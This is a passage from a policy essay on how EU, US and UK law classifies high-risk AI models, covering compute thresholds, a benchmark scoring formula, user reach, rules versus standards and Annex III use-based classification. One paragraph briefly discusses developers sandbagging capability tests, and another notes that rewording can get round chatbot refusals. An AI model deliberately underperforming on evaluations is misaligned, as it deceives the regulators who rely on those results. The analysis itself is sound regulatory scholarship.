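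It is less clear whether reach alone is enough. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or" an impact, and the preamble treats a significant effect on the market as a separate ground. Yet the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer of a popular model without such capabilities would have a serious argument that it can't pose a systemic risk, and only a court could settle the question.

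### Scoring capability with benchmarks

To make an "overall assessment", officials need a consistent way to compare models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) offer one in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. Their paper is in the same Joint Research Centre collection as the study by Erben and colleagues. It argues that test results are potentially more robust than compute or model size, partly because a model's ability depends heavily on the quality of its training data, which a count of operations does not measure.

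They propose six benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with ten options each. GPQA-diamond questions can take a human expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a mathematics test, and HumanEval tests short programming tasks. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test longer software and machine learning jobs that the model must carry out with tools. To limit costs, developers would run only part of each benchmark, such as 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

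The method combines the scores through principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted sum along which the models differ most. Earlier work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had found that three such sums accounted for about 97% of the variation in models' results. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the first four benchmarks on 33 models. They rescaled each benchmark so that all four had the same average and spread, and took the first component as a measure of general capability. It accounted for 69% of the variation. With each result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

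score = 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond − 5.25

A regulator then chooses a reference model on the border of the class and uses that model's score as the cut-off. The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration. GPT-4o's results, in the order of the formula, are 0.902, 0.476, 0.735 and 0.439. They give a score of 0.98 with these rounded weights, or 0.99 with the exact ones. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results are useful only for understanding the method.

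| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o (cut-off) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.3% | 39.3% | 73.3% | 15.2% | −1.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

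Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, reach the cut-off. Llama 3.1 405B does not, although Meta used nearly four times the EU's compute threshold to train it. A model can therefore exceed the compute threshold but fall short of the test cut-off, and its developer could use the test results to argue against the EU's presumption.

The choice of reference model matters far more than the statistics. If the regulator had picked o1-preview, which scored 2.79, only two of the 33 models would have qualified. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator as a matter of law, policy and risk, but say that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic choices by July 2025. They also found that the four benchmarks contributed almost equally, so a simple average would give much the same ranking. If the regulator wants a method that is easier to explain,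 they suggest a simpler version in which it could set the weights itself.

Most models would not need the full set of tests. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would not be tested further. The rest would have to score at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5 before they were given the expensive tests. These percentages are also illustrative. Developers could run the tests themselves under a fixed protocol, which specifies, for example, that the model reasons step by step and is given no worked examples. A multidisciplinary group of experts could choose the benchmarks, and the authority would revise the benchmarks, cut-off and protocol every six months.

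This procedure is more predictable than an open-ended assessment, but it also ends in a threshold, this time for test scores. Experts use their judgement to choose the tests and the reference model. After that, the formula largely determines whether a model is classified as high-risk, unless the Commission treats the score as only one of the Annex XIII criteria.

### Counting users

A widely used model can affect society even if it is far from the most capable. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. They are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot's slight lean towards one side of a political question may have a trivial effect on one user, but could shift public opinion across millions of conversations. Gender stereotypes, misinformation and a tilt towards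 American cultural norms can spread in the same way.

Unlike the harms of the most capable models, these arise from ordinary use, and they are less severe because reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are, but Röttger and colleagues think the harms from ordinary use are "almost certainly materialising right now". They propose that developers above certain sizes report monthly user numbers to the authority.

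User numbers are a sensible addition to the other criteria, but on their own they are a poor reason to impose the full set of duties. Protecting a model from theft, for example, does not reduce its political slant. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is more relevant, though developers would need different tests from those they use for cyberattacks or weapons. Röttger and colleagues leave out models used by a few people in critical places, such as hospitals or power grids, and a user count would miss these too.

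### Late and misleading tests

A panel can test a model only after it has been trained, and people may already be using it by the time the results are ready. The Act's preamble accepts some delay, on the ground that people may understand a model's full range of abilities better once it is on the market. Delay also matters less for models below the compute threshold, because regulators would have received no early notice of them anyway. Neither argument works for a model whose parameters anyone can download, because designating it later doesn't remove the copies people already have.

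Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1, a model built for long reasoning, came 31st of 33 because it repeatedly reached its text limit before answering. Its 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have excluded it at the first stage. The study reports this fault and describes the whole exercise as a proof of concept. It also seems to overrate the small and much older Llama 2 7B, listing it at 73% in mathematics, far above GPT-4o's 48%. That figure may be one of the few missing results that the study filled in by statistical estimation.

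Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how stable their ranking was. When they added random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points to every result, about 4% of model pairs changed order. Removing any one of the four benchmarks had a similarly small effect. But these checks start from the recorded results, so they can't detect a result that was badly wrong. A stable ranking also doesn't help much for models near the cut-off. Mistral Large missed it by 0.05, and fewer than two extra percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have taken it across.

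A developer might lower its scores on purpose, either by training the model to do badly or by testing it half-heartedly. Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that poor results would hurt the developer's reputation, that statistical checks and whistleblowers could expose cheating, and that the regulator's own result should prevail if it is much better than the developer's and was obtained with the same method. The reputation argument is convincing for general ability, since customers care how well a model writes code, but not for dangerous abilities. Customers won't switch to a rival because a model is bad at designing pathogens, so a developer has little commercial reason to look hard for that skill.

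General benchmarks don't measure those dangers directly. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that coding tests would reveal little about biological abilities, and they leave open whether their method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk. Another study in the collection, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks for particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It says these safety benchmarks are still being developed.

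Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In the 2025 data, the best model scored 95% on the mathematics test and 97% on HumanEval, which leaves little room to tell later models apart. The proposal would retire a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. HumanEval had not reached that point, but Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves suspected that it no longer separated the leading models. A regulator would therefore have to drop tests earlier than the rule requires. Public test questions can also leak into training data. Keeping the questions secret would address this, but developers then couldn't run the test themselves.

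Together, these faults make a high score much better evidence than a low one. A model that completes a hard task has shown that it can, while a failure may mean only that the testers used the wrong settings. Expert testing is therefore better suited to adding models that a compute threshold misses than to removing models from the high-risk class, and officials should demand stronger evidence for removal.

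### Slow procedures and limited access

The two-week deadlines apply only to the AI Office. The European Commission's regulation sets no time limit for the panel to prepare an alert or for the Commission to decide on designation. An expert who wants more information needs the support of 19 colleagues, then the AI Office's approval, and then an answer from the developer. Only the member in charge and the appointed contributors may see the answer, so most of those voting on an alert would have to rely on a few colleagues' account of it.

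The rules on pay don't encourage initiative either. Experts receive a fee for work the AI Office has requested, so the regulation appears to provide none for alerts that members start on their own. But these alerts matter most for this route, because they concern dangers the officials have not seen.

The Commission can avoid most of these steps by acting alone, and the October meeting showed that it can consult the panel quickly. The AI Office may also be looking for better access to models. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, presumably with evaluators working inside the developer. Such access would help with models already in the class but would do less to find a dangerous model that nobody has yet reported.

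### Discretion without a published line

A developer can calculate whether its model will pass 10^25 FLOP but can't predict how the Commission will weigh seven criteria that have no set weights, so it may not know whether to budget for the stricter duties. EU law reduces this uncertainty with published criteria, a reasoned alert and a right to ask for reassessment, and a published benchmark formula would reduce it further. Some uncertainty is also useful, since a fixed threshold lets developers design models to stay just below it.

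The United States went much further towards discretion in 2026. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice.

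Officials acted quickly in this case. The Commerce Department removed two models from the market without waiting for a panel vote or an agreed benchmark, and the models were back within 19 days. That speed would have been valuable if the models had posed an immediate danger. The EU's alert procedure could easily have taken longer than the whole episode, although the Commission can act without an alert.

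But the government had not published a rule for deciding which models it would stop. Developers could not check beforehand whether a model was at risk of withdrawal, and outsiders had no standard for judging whether officials treated competing companies alike. Publishing the framework would have answered part of this objection, but in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

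## The case for broad legal principles instead of a number

A government can publish its test for high-risk AI in advance without choosing a number. The US government published no test when it had models withdrawn in 2026. A legislature could instead write the danger it wants to prevent into law, and leave developers, regulators and courts to judge which models pose it. Lawyers call such a test a standard, like "drive with reasonable care", as opposed to a rule, like a speed limit of 50 km/h.

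### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court decides much of what a standard requires afterwards, such as when it judges whether a particular driver took reasonable care. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to study the traffic and choose a speed limit. But they are usually easier to use, because under a standard each driver has to work out what reasonable care requires, and a judge has to work it out again after an accident.

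Lawmakers pay the cost of creation once, while the cost of use recurs in every case. A rule is therefore cheaper overall when:

n × (s − r) > R − S

Here n is the number of cases, r and s are the costs of applying the rule and the standard to one case, and R and S are the costs of creating them. A speed limit governs millions of journeys, so even an expensive traffic study is worth its cost. Few companies train models near the frontier, and Erben and colleagues would have a threshold cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. On cost alone, a standard therefore looks more suitable for designating AI models than for regulating driving, especially since lawmakers have to keep revising a compute threshold and incur part of R again each time.

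Kaplow's other main point, which favours the rule, is that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A developer can estimate training compute while planning a model. Under a standard, it might not learn that the law required strong protection against theft until after someone had stolen the model.

Rules and standards also go wrong in different ways. The speed limit penalises a driver doing 55 on an empty road and allows 50 in thick fog. A standard could get both cases right, but drivers misjudge what it requires, and two judges may decide the same facts differently. Kaplow distinguishes how complex a law is from when its content is decided. A lower limit for foggy days would remove one of the errors and still be a rule. The 10^25 threshold is a very simple rule, and Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposed benchmark formula is a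 more complicated one. A better rule might fix some of the threshold's errors without the need for a standard.

### A standard for dangerous models

A law could instead apply the stricter duties to any model that could foreseeably contribute to serious and widespread harm. The developer would assess its own model first and record its reasons. The regulator could disagree, and a court would make the final decision. A small distilled model would qualify if it were dangerous enough, while a mediocre model trained with 10^26 operations would not.

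The court would need a way to decide what counts as serious and widespread. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) draws four criteria from fields such as finance and nuclear safety: how much of a system the harm affects, whether it damages institutions as well as individuals, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it spreads through connections that make it hard to predict. For example, the harm from a bank failure is local if only the bank's own customers lose money, but becomes systemic if the failure brings down other banks.

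Article 51(1)(a) of the EU AI Act already sets a standard of this sort by referring to high-impact capabilities in general terms. The 10^25 presumption is a rule that makes the standard easier to apply. European critics of the threshold mostly want classification to depend more on the standard and less on the number.

### Likelihood, severity and proportionality

The EU says the duties in its AI Act become stricter as risk rises. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, supports that aim but argues that the rules on general-purpose models do not follow it. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and training compute measures neither.

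Judging risk directly would mean estimating both the probability and the severity of harm. Suppose one model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of enabling a disaster that costs €10 billion, and another has a 50% chance each year of causing €1 million of damage. The expected harm is €10 million a year for the first and €500,000 a year for the second, so the first should be subject to heavier duties, whichever model took more compute to train.

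Ebers also wants regulators to weigh a technology's benefits, as EU law on medical devices does. A manufacturer may sell a device whose workings nobody can fully explain if its benefits outweigh that risk. The comparison is less direct for designation, which subjects a model to stricter duties without banning it. A regulator would mainly have to weigh the model's danger against the expense of those duties and any delay to useful work.

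The legal basis for this approach is proportionality, a principle in the EU's founding treaties. The EU's Court of Justice requires a measure to be suitable and necessary for its aim. If several measures would work, lawmakers must choose the least burdensome, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. A developer whose model passed the 10^25 threshold but had no dangerous abilities could argue that a short initial test would have been enough, but a court would probably still uphold the threshold. In *Fedesa*, the case Ebers quotes for the principle, the Court upheld a ban on certain hormones in livestock and gave lawmakers wide discretion. Proportionality is more useful as a guide to how the Commission should apply the Act, which is how Ebers uses it.

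Ebers has three objections to the 10^25 figure. First, risk also depends on a model's design, the quality of its training and the context in which people use it. Second, some models below the threshold can be as risky as models above it, and can even outperform larger ones. Third, according to the account Ebers relies on, France and Germany successfully lobbied to keep their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below the threshold. The more usual explanation is that the EU's drafters wanted to catch the leading models of the day, and one number could serve both aims. A political origin doesn't show that the number works badly, so the first two objections matter more. CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies, supported Ebers's research, which argues for lighter duties.

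The harder problem is that nobody has the statistics this approach needs. If the chance of the €10 billion disaster were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would fall to €100,000 and the ranking of the two models would reverse. Ebers distinguishes risks, which have known probabilities, from uncertainties, which nobody can quantify, and he accepts that risk-based regulation struggles with unknown dangers. The worst things a frontier model might do are mostly unknown dangers of this kind. He would therefore like the Commission to use its delegated powers to supplement or replace the compute figure with benchmarks based on real-world evidence. That rule would be more complicated and leave less to judgement than his general argument might suggest.

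### Whether high capability is enough

Hacker and colleagues argue that the Act, properly read, already requires more than high capability to classify a model as a systemic risk. They acknowledge that Article 51(1) puts a model in this class if it meets "any of the following" conditions, the first of which is high-impact capabilities. Read in isolation, that wording would cover every one of the most advanced models, including one with near-perfect safeguards that posed no such risk in practice. They consider this contrary to the law's purpose.

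They turn instead to the Act's definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. High capability satisfies only part of this definition, so they conclude that it is necessary but not sufficient for designation.

Other parts of the Act make this reading difficult. Under recital 111, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities, because such risks result from particularly high capabilities. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the law. The definition in Article 3(65) also has a purpose even if it plays no part in designation, because developers need it to identify the systemic risks that Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate.

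The best support for this reading is Article 52(2), which allows a developer to argue that its model, despite its high-impact capabilities, exceptionally presents no systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics". That would make no sense if capability settled the matter. But the provision leaves it to the developer to make the argument, and treats success as an exception. The most natural reading of the whole text is that high capability puts a model in the class, and the developer can get it out by showing that the risk is absent.

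The two readings differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. Article 52(2) as it stands keeps a model with unclear dangers in the class, whereas the model would stay out if the Commission had to prove systemic risk. The Commission would also reject the example of the well-guarded model, since its guidelines do not accept safeguards as a reason for exempting a model. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

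### Risks "specific to" the most advanced models

A further dispute concerns what it means for a risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues set out three possible readings.

- The type of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must arise only in the most advanced models. Almost nothing would qualify, because older models pose the same types of risk to some degree.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models.
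- The risk need only come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. Writing text would count, so false statements and large-scale discrimination could qualify.

They would prefer the third reading but conclude that the second fits the Act best, partly because recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capability. If an older model raises an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task from 1% to 2%, and a new one raises it to 10%, the extra danger is specific to the new model. But if both models invent damaging claims about real people equally often, that risk is not systemic in the Act's sense, even if it hurts many people.

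The reference to the "Union market" could narrow the definition further. If the phrase covered only commercial effects, a model that discriminated against millions of people might fall outside the definition. Hacker and colleagues favour a broader reading because the Act also aims to protect fundamental rights.

Hacker and colleagues think the AI Act's underlying mistake is using one concept to decide both what counts as systemic risk and which developers owe stricter duties. A model can do serious and widespread damage without being among the most advanced, as image generators that produce fake nude pictures have shown. It can also stop being among the most advanced when better models appear, yet remain as dangerous as before. They would define systemic risk by its harm and how it spreads, and decide separately who owes the stricter duties. For that second decision they accept fixed thresholds,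 such as training compute, a benchmark score or company size, provided that lawmakers acknowledge in the law that they chose them for practical reasons. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar design. It uses a fixed number of users to decide which platforms it covers and sets out broad categories of risk for those platforms to assess.

### The UK's principles

The United Kingdom went furthest in relying on general principles. Its 2023 white paper set out five: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. The government asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields and did not at first put them into law. Under this approach, nobody designates a model as high-risk. The data protection regulator might examine a hiring tool's use of personal data, but no regulator is responsible for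 the language model the tool is built on.

In September 2026 the UK still had no general AI law and relied on existing law in areas such as data protection, product safety and employment, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A government spokesperson conceded that the country "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". By December the government had decided to seek international agreement on safeguards through its 2027 G20 presidency before introducing a dedicated law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

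General law can be uncertain, as a dispute that autumn showed. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who thought the minister was overstating the position. Training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to lawsuits from copyright owners, which is different from a ban. The courts have not settled the point, because Getty Images dropped its training claim against the developer Stability AI for lack of evidence that training had happened in the UK.

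Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calls for more definite law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee notes that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator and depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, the first being that the framework does not define acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Its recommendations include a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which would be a standard in Kaplow's sense, and targeted rules for known risks. According to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), ministers had meanwhile proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give them very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

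### Carey's objection

A broad standard may not become clearer with time. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the EU's concept of systemic risk makes uncertainty "a stable and normative part of the legal system". The definition of high-impact capabilities is circular, since it refers to whatever the most advanced models can do. A developer can use it to identify which models to compare its own with, but not which harm to prevent. Regulators and courts have to find experts to fill that gap while the science is unsettled, and every revision of the test relies on experience with earlier models.

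Carey's other main objection is that the Act lets private companies make decisions that belong to lawmakers. Much of the detail about systemic risk is in a voluntary code of practice. More than a thousand interested parties took part in drafting it, including the developers whose models it covers. Developers know the most about their models, so Carey expects them to focus on risks they can measure with technical tests and to neglect effects on democracy or fundamental rights.

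The final code, published in July 2025, partly supports this. It names four systemic risks that developers must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination is not among them. This omission doesn't prove that the companies got their way. Hacker and colleagues describe the list as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who wanted equal attention to fundamental rights.

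Carey does not recommend the compute threshold as the solution. The figure of 10^25 is precise, but it too does not specify which harm the law is meant to prevent. Carey also gives an example of a precise rule that went wrong. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, and scientists later questioned whether catching the larger fish was better for the stock.

### Guidance, codes and decisions

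Defenders of a standard can reply that the uncertainty comes from the technology, and that a number only hides it. They can also point to the tools Ebers lists for making a standard more definite: guidelines, delegated acts, technical standards, codes of practice and court rulings. The AI Act provides for all of them, and the code of practice has already turned an open definition into four named risks. Developers helped write the code, but the Commission enforces the Act and the courts have the final say on what the Act means.

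Published decisions can also make a broad principle more predictable, though more slowly. "Reasonable care" is vague, but generations of accident cases have made its application fairly predictable, and a driver's insurer can usually tell who will lose. Each published decision on an AI model would likewise help the next developer predict how the principle applies to its own model.

This reply is weaker for frontier AI than for driving. Because there are few frontier models, a standard takes little work to apply, but decisions also accumulate slowly, and a ruling about one generation of models may not help much with the next. The Commission has apparently not yet designated any model below the threshold. A law could speed this up by letting a developer ask for a binding answer before it starts training. The regulator would then have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, probably from its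 planned size, data and compute.

### What certainty is worth before a training run

A developer planning a model has to decide whether to prepare for the stricter duties before it knows if they will apply. Suppose preparing from the start costs $4 million, while adding the same security and testing after training costs $16 million because it delays the release. If the developer thinks there is a 25% chance that the law will cover its model, preparing now and waiting both have an expected cost of $4 million. If it could find out in advance, it would prepare only when necessary, which would lower the expected cost to $1 million and save it $3 million on average.

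With the same costs, certainty is worth $600,000 to a developer with a 5% chance of being covered and $200,000 to one with a 95% chance. The leading companies know that any sensible test will cover their largest models, so they gain little from a fixed number. A fixed number is worth most to companies that could fall on either side of the test, which also tend to have less money. At the 2024 prices used earlier, $3 million is nearly a quarter of the cost of a 10^25 training run but about 2% of the cost of a 10^26 run.

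A compute threshold gives a developer only part of the certainty it needs. The developer can calculate whether its model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act then requires it to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, which is a broad legal standard. Before training starts, the developer can know that the duties will apply but not how much testing and protection will satisfy the AI Office.

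## The case for classifying by use

When a developer plans a training run, it can't know everything its customers will do with the model. People who favour classifying by use therefore think the strict duties should apply later, when somebody uses the model for a particular purpose. A language model that suggests recipes does little damage if it makes a mistake. The same model can cause people to miss out on jobs or loans if an employer or a bank relies on its answers, even though its training compute and benchmark scores are the same in both cases.

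Classification by use also covers models far too small to reach any compute threshold, such as a simple formula that a bank uses to refuse loans. Even Heim and Koessler would leave hiring discrimination to rules on use.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom made the best-known political case for this view when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. His veto message objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill would have imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

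The warning about smaller models is an argument against compute thresholds, but not an argument specifically for classifying by use, since a test of capabilities would also catch a dangerous small model. Newsom offered no evidence that use predicts harm better than compute does. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and takes no account of how anyone uses the model. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, whereas SB 1047 would also have imposed requirements such as being able to shut a model down completely. Newsom may have objected less to the threshold than to the duties SB 1047 attached to it.

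### Technological neutrality

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025), written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, makes a more systematic case for classifying by use. Technological neutrality is the principle that law should regulate what a product does and leave companies free to choose how to build it. For example, a neutral rule on hiring software applies equally to a large language model, a simple formula and a technique not yet invented.

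The EU AI Act began as a law of this kind, with duties that depended on the context of a system's use. After ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, lawmakers added a second set of rules for general-purpose models. Meyers and colleagues argue that the compute thresholds in those rules depart from neutrality because they reduce a judgement about a model's qualities to one technical measurement. Companies and officials then spend their effort working out whether a model exceeds the threshold, and perhaps gaming it, instead of examining the danger itself. Like other critics, they also warn that distillation and specialised small models may make the threshold a poor proxy for risk.

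Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI services, supported the project, although the authors take sole responsibility for its conclusions. The argument gives the EU a good reason to keep reviewing its threshold, which is roughly what the paper recommends. It is a weaker argument for classifying by use alone, since benchmarks and expert panels can also assess a model without regard to how it was built. Dropping the threshold also doesn't make classification simple. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) devote about 140 pages to the uses on the EU's list.

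### Intended purpose and the EU's list

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising and sales statements, and technical documentation. The provider has to decide whether the system is high-risk before selling it or putting it into service, so a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

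A system can become high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it qualifies if it is a regulated product that needs a safety assessment by an outside body, or a safety component of such a product. Lawmakers narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in 2026. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces their reasons, software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count.

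Under Article 6(2), a system qualifies if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The list has eight areas:

- biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance
- critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential services, including public benefits, credit and some insurance
- law enforcement
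- migration, asylum and border control
- courts and democratic processes

Only specified uses within these areas count, and the European Commission can add others through a delegated act. Small differences in use can change the classification. A system that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, but one that scores only companies is not, even if a company's owner personally backs the loan. An accounting firm's use of AI to detect money laundering falls outside the law enforcement category because the firm is meeting its own legal duties, not working on behalf of the police.

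Whether a person checks the system's output doesn't affect the listing. The European Commission considers that human involvement can't change a system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from high-risk status, along with risk management, data checks, technical documentation and record-keeping.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

Some software used in a sensitive area has almost no effect on anyone. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that the system does at least one of four things:

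- performs a narrow procedural task, such as removing duplicate documents
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing a finished text
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the relevant legal provisions

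The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. A system that sorts university applications by the level of study applied for can be exempt. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" involves a judgement that may affect the decision, so a system that does this can't rely on the exemption for procedural tasks. A company also can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into several harmless-looking components. If their joint output materially influences decisions about people, the Commission treats them as one system, including when they are AI agents working together.

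The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as reliability or performance at work. Most software that compares people will therefore not qualify for it.

The European Commission's examples for recruitment show how much depends on the task:

| What the system does | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks or scores applicants for a recruiter | High-risk | It evaluates people and shapes the shortlist |
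| Chooses which social media users see a job advertisement | High-risk | It affects who hears about the job |
| Organises CVs in a searchable database | Exempt | It has no material effect on selection |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt | It handles only logistics |
| Checks anonymised records of past hiring for bias | Exempt | It examines completed decisions |
| Helps a candidate improve a CV | Not a listed use | The candidate controls it, not the employer |

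These distinctions are mostly sensible, but the one between the database and the ranking tool is slight. A tool that produces a shortlist from a recruiter's criteria is high-risk, yet the recruiter could get much the same list by running a few searches in the exempt database. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, under the supervision of national authorities, so officials may never review many of these borderline decisions.

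### Systems offered for any task

A recruitment tool has an obvious purpose, but companies sell general-purpose chatbots for writing emails, explaining contracts, analysing spreadsheets and any other tasks customers choose. If a chatbot's purpose is whatever its provider intends, a provider that names no particular use might seem to intend either none of the listed high-risk uses or all of them.

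In paragraph 12 of its draft, the European Commission says that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, it would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, making the system high-risk. The Commission would apply this in particular where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable, as they are for hiring with any good chatbot.

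A provider that wants to avoid this has to exclude the high-risk uses "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote those uses. For example, a company could not rely on a contract term prohibiting hiring decisions if it advertised the chatbot as a quick way to find the best of 50 candidates.

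The draft is the European Commission's official position for consultation and is not settled law. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the Commission published it on 19 May 2026 and that the consultation was due to close on 23 June. The Commission appears not to have adopted a final version by early December, and even the final guidelines will not bind the courts.

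The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It says providers may find this presumption hard to escape, since many advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) advises providers not to promote high-risk uses unless they are ready to sell a high-risk system. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* warns that contractual exclusions need "coherent operational substance" behind them.

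According to Dantas, in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, the large model developers have a more fundamental objection. He says they argue that a literal reading of paragraph 12 would make almost every general-purpose system high-risk, because people can use such a system for any task, and that the Act's separate treatment of general-purpose models would then lose its meaning. Dantas represents a Portuguese technology cooperative on the Advisory Forum, a body of companies, academics and civil society groups that advises the Commission on the Act.

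Dantas replies that the developers have misread the paragraph. He argues that a chatbot is high-risk if it is sold as suitable for everything without a genuine exclusion, not merely because it can rank job applicants. He adds that developers already train their chatbots to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons, so they can block other uses too.

His reading of the text is right, and the two sets of rules can coexist because one applies to models and the other to systems. The comparison with weapons is less convincing. A request for bomb-making instructions is suspicious whoever sends it, but a request to compare ten CVs could come from a recruiter, a careers adviser or a student doing an exercise. A chatbot that refused all three would be less useful, and a recruiter could often get round the refusal by rewording the request. The draft clearly requires consistent instructions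 and marketing, but it doesn't say whether the chatbot must also refuse such requests.

The developers' better legal argument rests on the wording of the Act. Article 3(12) refers to uses "specified" in the provider's materials, and a provider that never mentions hiring has arguably not specified it. Foreseeability is also an odd test of intention, because the Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose. Lawmakers have explicitly covered unintended results elsewhere. In 2026 they banned AI systems that make nude images of real people without consent, and they included systems not intended for this if they foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The high-risk rules have no equivalent provision for unintended uses.

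The Commission can answer that Article 3(12) mentions advertising, so a provider that advertises its chatbot for every business task has specified hiring as one of its uses. This argument is much weaker when the company says nothing about personnel departments than when it markets to them, where the argument is strong.

### From August 2026 to December 2027

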